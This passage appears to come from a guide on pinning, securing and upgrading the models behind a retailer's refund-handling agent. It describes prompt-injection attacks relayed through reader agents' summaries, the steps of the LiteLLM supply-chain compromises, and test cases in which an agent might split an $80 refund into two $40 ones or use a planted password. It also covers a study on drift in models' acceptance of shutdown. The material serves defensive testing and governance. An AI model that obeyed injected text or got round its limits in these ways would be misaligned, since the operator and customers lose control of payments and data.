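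A resistant model may protect the chain best when it writes the summary. In a pilot with PDFs, Wang ran each pair of different models three times. When Haiku 4.5 wrote the summary for GPT-4o-mini, the marker never entered memory. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary for Haiku, Haiku's report contained the marker in two of the three runs. Wang infers that Claude models filter injected instructions when they write but not when they read.

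In the larger text experiment, by contrast, Haiku read a poisoned record straight from memory in 20 runs and never obeyed it. The two failures in the pilot may be scoring errors, because Haiku's job was to send a report based on the summary, and a report that merely copied the marker to the proper recipient would have counted as an executed attack. Wang describes checking 22 of the 49 compromised text runs in the table for a similar error, but mentions no such check for the PDFs.

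A missing marker also doesn't prove that a summary is harmless, because an agent could drop the marker and keep the request. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 are partly due to easy attacks, since Wang used undisguised instructions that didn't adapt to the model. Gray Swan's attackers usually succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts.

A better argument for the pipeline is that ordinary code could allow it to send reports only to the supervisor, a defence Wang didn't test. The injected attack required sending mail to an attacker's address, so this code would have blocked those messages whichever model wrote them. Without such code, the outcome depends on the models and on which of them reads the attacker's text first.

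### Reader agents

The reader agent that OpenClaw recommends would fill that first position. In the mailbox, a Haiku reader without tools would summarise each email, and a Sonnet agent would decide on the refund.

This prevents a hijacked reader from issuing refunds or looking up other customers' orders. It also keeps the attacker's exact wording out of the stronger agent's context, unless the reader copies it. But a summary can still carry an instruction, as it did in all 16 runs with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. It can also carry a false fact, such as "The customer's teapot arrived cracked and a manager has approved a $50 refund," which contains no command and may be harder to spot. The stronger agent may give this claim more weight than it would give the email, because the claim comes from another agent and is worded like an agent's report.

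A form with fixed fields removes most of this risk, as long as the program rejects anything else and checks that the order belongs to the sender. An attacker who fully controls the reader can then only submit a false complaint. A free-text box marked "other details" would reopen the channel.

A form gives the stronger agent little to put in a sympathetic reply, so the reader model can draft the reply instead. The reader model has seen only this sender's email, and the program sends the draft only to that sender. A hijacked reader model could still promise money that never arrives, which would be embarrassing but cheaper than paying it.

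If the reader only fills in a form, a cheap model such as Haiku 5.5 is a sensible choice. Reading 10,000 emails once each would cost about $5.50, compared with $110 for Sonnet, and the checks limit what a hijacked reader can do. The retailer would still have to measure how often it misclassifies complaints. If the reader writes free-text summaries, it needs to resist injected instructions as well as the agent it protects does, because any instruction that survives the summary reaches the tools. Price is a poor guide here too, since Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini are both small models and had opposite results in Wang's study.

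### Enforcing the approval at a gateway

A gateway is a service between a company's agents and the model providers that decides which model receives each request. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning*, a set of requirements from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, pairs such a gateway with a registry of approved models. The registry must name an immutable version of each model, and a change of version at the provider requires a new approval. For the mailbox agent, the gateway and the agent's program could enforce these rules:

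| Rule | Mailbox agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted model | exactly `claude-haiku-5-5`, at medium effort |
| Permitted hosts | Anthropic, and Bedrock once the retailer has tested it |
| Tool credentials | valid only for a run under the approved configuration |
| Log | model requested, model named in the response, host, time, prompt and tool-list versions |
| No approved model available | hold the email in a queue |

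The permitted model has to be an exact snapshot. Some companies instead give an agent a key that allows any model whose name matches a pattern such as `anthropic/*`. LiteLLM (2026), the maker of a widely used open-source gateway, reported that in February its software rejected Sonnet 4.6 for about three hours for customers with such keys, because an internal list was out of date. LiteLLM treated this as a fault and fixed it, since the pattern was supposed to allow the new model immediately. That behavior is a problem for a company that pins its models.

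If the gateway sends a request to a substitute model, the agent's program still holds the password to the payment service and can carry out the substitute's tool calls. The program can guard against this by checking that each response names the approved model before it carries out a tool call. The payment service can also require a short-lived credential that the retailer's systems issue for one run of one approved configuration. Sub-agents then need their own credentials, with less access. These checks don't prove which weights produced the answer, because a faulty intermediary could return the approved model's name with another model's text.

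The log should contain only those few fields, not whole requests. In March, LiteLLM found that one of its logging features could record customers' API keys in plain text, where anyone with access to the logs could read them.

### When no approved model is available

Refusing to act does little harm in the mailbox case during a short outage. About 210 emails arrive in half an hour, and their senders can wait. An automatic acknowledgement that uses no model would reassure them.

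The risk of using a substitute for half an hour is also small. If the retailer receives ten hostile messages a month, there is about a 0.7 per cent chance that one arrives in a given half-hour. Even if every attack succeeded and caused a $5,000 loss, the expected loss would be $35. For an agent that could lose $200,000, it would be about $1,400. These figures assume that attacks arrive at random, but providers publish their outages, and an attacker could wait for one. Refusing the substitute is therefore a good rule for the mailbox, because a delay does little harm, and for a sensitive system, because the substitute could do so much.

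The rule creates a large backlog when a model disappears for weeks. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after an export directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Tech Trenches, Fable returned to GitHub's coding assistant 19 days later, and a second host would not have helped, because Amazon withdrew both models as well. The retailer's queue would reach 190,000 emails in that time. A company that can't accept such a backlog needs a second model from another maker, already tested and approved for the same job. Tech Trenches expects most teams to refuse to pay for one until they have lost a model once.

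The retailer can also approve a substitute for only part of the job. For example, Luna might answer general questions about returns, without order lookup or the refund tool, while refund requests are held.

A gateway has to be deliberately set up to refuse a request instead of making a substitution. Cloudflare's *Troubleshooting* describes a setting that does this for payment credentials. If a customer turns it on and supplies no provider key of its own, the gateway returns an error instead of charging the request to the customer's Cloudflare account. A similar rule for models would return an error instead of switching to another model.

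The gateway itself can also fail. In September, one LiteLLM customer's provider kept returning errors while a database the gateway relied on was unreachable. Each retry roughly doubled the size of the gateway's record of failed attempts, until the gateway's processes ran out of memory and thousands of requests failed.

### The LiteLLM compromises

A gateway usually holds the keys to every provider a company uses, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM's software twice in 2026.

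On 24 March, attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages, where they were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the malware's targets, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the environment variables in which many programs keep their API keys. PyPI (2026) traced the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used on its own code. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, was safe because it pinned its dependencies.

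In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in that attack to 2,488 corporate domains (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) sets out the project's account of how this happened:

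1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a file containing a master key for an experimental agent platform to a public code repository. The team noticed and flagged it, but nobody revoked the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. There the attacker found a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to every repository.
3. With that access, the attacker obtained similar tokens for two engineers.
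4. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its release rules so that any two engineers could publish a version. The attacker used one token to start the release and another to approve it.

The second step is a familiar error on a larger scale. The platform needed to propose code changes, but its token let it do anything the owner could.

This time the Docker images were malicious too, for about two and a half hours. Anyone who installed the image during that period under a name such as `latest` or `main-stable` got the malware, because those names are aliases. A company that had pinned version 1.106.2 and didn't upgrade was safe. Checking the signature didn't help, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious version.

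The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM there. It also searched the gateway's database for stored provider keys. Encryption might not have protected them: Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026), about a separate set of flaws, notes that an attacker who controls the gateway's host can also read the secret that decrypts the stored keys. About four and a half hours after the October release, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

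A pin on the gateway needs maintenance like any other pin. After the March attack, LiteLLM named version 1.82.6 as safe to pin. LiteLLM (2026) later disclosed that versions from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 allowed SQL injection in the code that checks API keys. A company that followed the March advice and didn't check for later notices avoided the malware but still ran a vulnerable version.

The retailer could give each agent its own provider key instead of using a gateway. For one mailbox agent that may be the better choice, since the program can check the model name itself. With dozens of agents, the keys would be spread across many machines, and every team would have to enforce the approvals separately. A gateway is easier to supervise, but it must be protected as a high-sensitivity system.

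The payment password should stay out of the gateway. A thief with the retailer's Anthropic key can run models at the retailer's expense until someone revokes the key, but can't issue refunds with it. An attacker who controls the gateway can do more, because the agent's program treats whatever the gateway returns as the model's answer. The attacker could return a request for a $50 refund that no model wrote, with `claude-haiku-5-5` in the field for the model's name. The loss would be limited only by the payment code's checks on whose order it is and how much the agent has already paid out that day.

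## Testing, approving and retiring a pinned model

If the retailer had pinned Haiku 4.5 in late 2025 and never updated the pin, a year later it would still have been running a model far easier to hijack than Haiku 5.5. The main objection to pinning is that it preserves old weaknesses like this one and only postpones the upgrade. Providers eventually switch old models off, and the retailer must then upgrade by the provider's deadline, perhaps during its busiest season.

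The objection is right about neglected pins, but upgrading without tests is also risky. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang describes a customer of Promptfoo, a maker of testing software, that moved an agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. In Promptfoo's tests, the agent's resistance to injected instructions fell from 94 to 71 per cent because the newer model followed instructions more literally, including those hidden in documents. Zang doesn't give the number of attacks. The drop could easily be chance if there were 17 per model (16 and 12 successful defences), but would be beyond reasonable doubt if there were 100. An output filter, stricter limits on tools and a revised prompt fixed the problem without a return to the old model.

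### Notice periods and retirement dates

According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as its Codex models. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

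| Model | Date of notice | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |

OpenAI gave half the notice its policy seems to require before shutting down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It gives no reason, and a user on the OpenAI community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". Companies should therefore plan for less notice than the policy suggests.

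Companies that reach a model through another service may have different deadlines. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant would drop Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, three months before Anthropic's retirement date. It gave Opus 4.6 the same deadline, although Anthropic had promised to keep that model until at least February 2027. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, normally gives 14 days' notice but may adjust this for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Deadlines can also be later than the developer's. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* set 11 May 2026 as the end date for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly 12 weeks after Anthropic retired it.

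Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model. The dates in the middle column come from an early 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which predates any retirement announcement for these three models.

| Model | Earliest date given in early 2026 | Date Anthropic later set |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
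| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

All three models were retired within about two months of their earliest retirement date, so a customer can treat that date as a forecast. For Haiku 5.5, it is 7 October 2027.

### An owner and an expiry date

The retailer could give its Haiku 5.5 pin an expiry date of 7 July 2027. That would leave three months for the upgrade even if Anthropic retired the model on the earliest possible date, and it would limit how long the retailer kept a model with outdated resistance to attacks. The University of Texas at Dallas, which runs its own AI service, publishes a list of models with their removal dates and successors. It scheduled Haiku 3 for removal on 20 March 2026, a month before Anthropic's deadline.

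An expiry date only works if a named owner has to act on it. Providers email retirement notices to customers, but the email may go to a developer who has left the company. The owner also needs to know which programs use the model, and Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model. OpenAI's API includes a `shutdown_date` field for models with a planned end, so a short program could check it every morning and warn the owner.

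If nobody replaces a pinned model before it is retired, the agent stops. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of the automation platform that any workflow still using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. The retailer's gateway would hold the mail in a queue, which would grow by 10,000 messages a day. Somebody would then be under pressure to change one line and let an untested model issue refunds.

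The owner may also have to act before the expiry date. If someone publishes an attack that reliably beats Haiku 5.5, waiting until July would be reckless, but switching to an untested model the same afternoon could be worse. The retailer can take away the refund tool right away without changing the pin, then test the successor while employees handle refunds.

### An upgrade, step by step

The retailer's approval already describes the old configuration, but the owner should also store copies of the prompt and tests in the retailer's own files, because providers retire tools as well as models. OpenAI has scheduled both its stored prompts and its evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026.

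Some settings may not carry over to a new model. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues advise setting the temperature explicitly, which is possible with Haiku 4.5, but Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error for any temperature other than the default. A developer moving to one of these models has to remove the setting, use the prompt to influence how varied the answers are, and test that prompt as part of the new configuration.

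**Both snapshots should run on the same tasks.** The retailer could take 500 past emails, remove personal details, and give each email to both models with the same fake order records. Running the two models in the same week reduces the chance that a change in the provider's serving layer will look like a difference between the models. The test should include ordinary requests that the agent should grant, because a model that refuses every suspicious-looking refund will score well on security but anger customers with legitimate requests.

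**Tests should cover harm as well as quality.** The injection tests need to deliver attacks in emails and attachments, as real attackers would. Zang also recommends attempts to misuse tools and extract data, attacks in several languages, and attacks that build up over several messages. To test for unauthorised action, the retailer can give the model a task it can't finish within its permissions, such as refunding a customer $80 when the limit is $50. The model should pass the case to an employee, but it might instead try two refunds of $40.

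Unused permissions need their own test, because the old model's good record doesn't cover them. The owner can compare the approved tools with six months of logs and list everything the old model was allowed to do but never did. The retailer can remove any of these permissions that the agent has never needed. For the rest, testers can set a trap, such as a fake password in a backup folder, and see whether the new model uses it.

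**Start with reduced access and widen it in stages.** The retailer could use these four stages:

| Stage | Mail the new model receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | copies of all 10,000 emails a day | look up orders; the program records its refunds and replies but sends nothing |
| Drafts | 100 emails a day | propose refunds and replies for an employee to approve |
| Small share | 1,000 emails a day | refund up to $50 each and $500 a day |
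| Full | all mail | refund up to $50 each and $5,000 a day |

The shadow stage costs about $16.50 a day with a model priced like Haiku 5.5. In the drafts stage, 100 reviews a day at 30 seconds each take an employee 50 minutes. Assigning customers to models at random keeps the comparison fair, and keeping each conversation on one model prevents a customer from being switched partway through.

The program should be able to restore the whole old configuration, including the prompt, because a prompt rewritten for the new model may work badly with the old one. The retailer can test this by switching an hour of mail back to the old configuration. Switching back doesn't recover refunds that the new model has already paid, so the daily limit starts low.

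The retailer can switch back to the old snapshot only until the provider retires it. With 61 days' notice, as for Sonnet 4.5, the retailer could spend two weeks on tests and one week on each of the first three stages. That would leave just under four weeks at full access with the option to switch back. A month's delay would use up all of that time. The retailer might gain more time by approving a second host that keeps the model longer. OpenAI also sometimes sells dedicated capacity for models it has shut down.

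### How many tests are enough

Suppose the retailer wants to show that fewer than 0.5 per cent of malicious emails would produce a refund. It needs about 600 independent trials without a successful attack, according to the $3/n$ rule it used when choosing its models. The rule works because the chance of seeing no successful attack in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$ if the true rate is $p$, and this chance falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$. If one attack works, the retailer needs about 950 trials in total to support the same claim.

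Requiring 600 clean trials would also reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2 per cent, well below the limit, would complete 600 trials without a failure only 30 per cent of the time. The retailer should decide before testing how many extra trials it will run after a failure. Otherwise it may be tempted to repeat the test until the model passes.

Comparing two models takes more trials than checking one against a limit. To distinguish failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each model needs roughly

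$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 0.5 per cent from 0.2 per cent, the retailer would need about 6,000 trials per version.

Running 12,000 trials on a model priced like Haiku 5.5 would cost about $20. Writing 6,000 different malicious emails would be much harder. Sending 100 emails 60 times each would not be a substitute, because the attempts would not be independent. If six wordings of the same attack always succeed or fail together, 600 results with no successful attack count as only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the attack success rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

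Live mail can't replace the injection tests either, because if ten hostile messages arrive each month, collecting 600 would take five years. Ordinary mistakes are easier to measure because every email counts as a trial, as long as someone checks the result. The drafts stage supplies 600 checked emails in six days.

A company that can't run thousands of trials has several options:

- **Use harder attacks.** If proven attacks work 40 per cent of the time on one model and 20 per cent on the other, about 80 trials per model are enough to tell them apart. The result doesn't give the rate for ordinary attacks, but it shows which model resists these better.
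- **Compare the models task by task.** Suppose the new model fails 12 tasks that the old one completed, and completes three that the old one failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3.5 per cent of the time.
- **Accept a looser limit and reduce the possible harm.** Sixty clean trials support a claim of less than 5 per cent. That may be enough for an agent that drafts refunds but not for one that issues them.
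- **Put the rule in code.** The retailer can check a $50 cap with a handful of tests, because the program applies it the same way every time.

The company can also keep testing after approval. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, argue that a single passing run is weak evidence, while consistently high scores over several weeks are strong evidence. They recommend repeating the tests whenever the model, prompt or code changes, and at regular intervals between changes.

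### Counting changed decisions

A test against correct answers requires someone to decide what is correct. During the shadow stage, the retailer can first look for emails on which the two models acted differently. Abbas and colleagues define drift between consecutive versions of a system as

$$D = P\bigl(\text{old}(x) \neq \text{new}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is a request picked at random from the agent's normal work, and $\text{old}(x)$ and $\text{new}(x)$ are the types of outcome that the two versions choose for it, such as answering, refusing, asking a person or authorising an action. $D$ is therefore the share of requests whose outcome changes. In this invented example, both models process the same 1,000 emails:

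| Old model's outcome | New model refunds | New model only replies | New model asks an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund (400) | 380 | 5 | 15 |
| Reply only (500) | 12 | 484 | 4 |
| Ask an employee (100) | 8 | 2 | 90 |

The outcome changed for 46 emails, so $D$ is 4.6 per cent. The new model paid 20 customers whom the old one would not have paid without asking, and stopped paying 20 others. Each model issued 400 refunds, so a manager who watched only the total would have seen no change. An employee could read all 46 emails in under half an hour, starting with the 20 new refunds.

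A high $D$ is a reason to look at the emails, but not in itself a reason to reject the model, because the changes may be improvements. A low $D$ can also hide problems. If the old model refunded $38 for a teapot and the new one refunds $48, both outcomes count as a refund, so $D$ misses the difference. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend separately scoring whether answers are correct. They propose the measure but did not test it on a real system.

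Some of the 46 changes may also be due to chance. The retailer can estimate how many by running the old model twice on the same emails and calculating $D$ between the two runs. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT versions, the same version gave different outputs on repeated runs 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time. If the old mailbox model's outputs differed between runs on 4 per cent of emails, a $D$ of 4.6 per cent would be little evidence that the new model was different.

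### An instrument for drift in disposition

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses that kind of repeat run to test a model's general tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The self-interest test, for example, uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, to check whether the model turns down money, access or influence that it doesn't need for its task. Another model classifies the answers, and drift is the change in the share of acceptable answers.

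Kaplan first compared two samples from each unchanged model. The self-interest test found a difference in two of 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. He then trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers to see how much drift the test could detect.

The smallest drift the test would detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 from the sample-size formula. This was about three percentage points at best, on self-interest with Qwen reasoning before it answered. With reasoning off, or with Llama, it was about 6.5 to 11 points. The harmful-request test used only 35 questions, and the smallest change it could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points.

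This resolution is far too coarse for rare failures. An increase in unauthorised refunds from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent is only 0.3 points, a tenth of the smallest drift the test could reliably detect. Halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions, so detecting a 0.3-point change would take about 3,000. A company could use a test like this to notice a broad change in a model's behaviour, but it would still need separate tests of its own agent's actions.

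The most useful result for a company is that the effect of harmful training data seemed to depend on the reasoning setting. After training on data that was 75 per cent harmful, Qwen seemed almost unchanged on the self-interest test with reasoning on. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than after training on correct advice alone. The retailer should therefore test a new model at the effort level the agent will use. If a developer later lowers the effort to save money, the test results may no longer apply.

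Kaplan caused the drift deliberately by training small models on bad advice. The results don't show how much a provider's ordinary release changes a model's tendencies, or whether drift is hidden in the same way in much larger models.

### Published schemes for controlling model changes

Three published schemes differ in what should happen when a model changes and in how much anyone has tested them.

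FINOS describes a full process for financial institutions. Besides the registry and gateway, it covers supplier contracts, tests of performance, bias and security, gradual release, rollback, and an inventory with an owner for each model. Suppliers should give advance notice, publish detailed release notes, let customers test new versions, and never force an update on a production system. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a kitchenware retailer will probably have to accept the standard ones. FINOS doesn't specify how many tests to run or what failure rate to accept, and it reports no trial of the process.

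*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds measurable conditions. The company writes a production contract, a list of rules the model's behaviour must satisfy. It groups its tests by risk, and a compatibility gate blocks the new version if any group misses its threshold, however well the other groups score. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, more than 95 per cent of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may fail the security tests.

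They tried this by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. The results support testing each group separately. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from one model to the next, while tasks with structured output often broke. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data nobody requested. A program written for the old format could fail on either output, even if the new model was more capable.

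The trial was too small to show that the gate is reliable. A model that fails a prompt 20 per cent of the time would pass five runs in a row about a third of the time. One function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, which the researchers consider a sign of a silent change at Anthropic. Chance could also explain it, since other prompts passed in one run and failed in another. The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to set them properly.

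*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes the strictest response to a provider changing the model behind an agent. The company would immediately suspend the agent and discard its record of normal reasoning. The agent would have to pass validation again before resuming work, with no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk classes. For the highest class, the company would check for a new version every hour and collect at least 500 examples of the agent's reasoning during validation.

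Their simulation had 17 agents and used randomly generated vectors in place of a language model's reasoning. When one agent failed, the rules blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it, as designed. The simulation didn't include a change of model version, so the suspension rule remains untested.

| Scheme | While the company tests the new model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FINOS | the old version keeps working | no trial reported |
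| Compatibility gates | the company holds back the update until it passes | small trial by hand |
| Suspension | the agent stops | simulation that left out version changes |

Suspending the mailbox agent for a planned upgrade would do more harm than good, because the old snapshot still works and a three-day suspension would leave 30,000 emails waiting. Suspension makes sense when the model changes without warning, for example if a response names a model that the retailer hasn't approved. The old configuration is no longer running at that point, and the retailer may have nothing safe to keep using. The retailer could follow FINOS's process for planned upgrades, add thresholds like those of Chishti and colleagues, and save suspension for unplanned changes.

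### Legal duties when a model changes

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The definition doesn't mention model versions or weights, so replacing a snapshot counts only if it meets these conditions.

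Banks also have to follow their supervisors' guidance on model risk. Narayanan and Nagaraj write that traditional guidance requires an inventory of each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status, and assumes that a model stays the same until the bank records a change. They argue that a provider's new release isn't a change by the bank, so its ordinary controls may miss the release and the inventory may list a model as validated when a different one is running. This problem is most serious for a bank that calls an alias. If the bank pins a snapshot, the weights change only when someone at the bank edits the model ID, and its existing change process can require approval for that edit.
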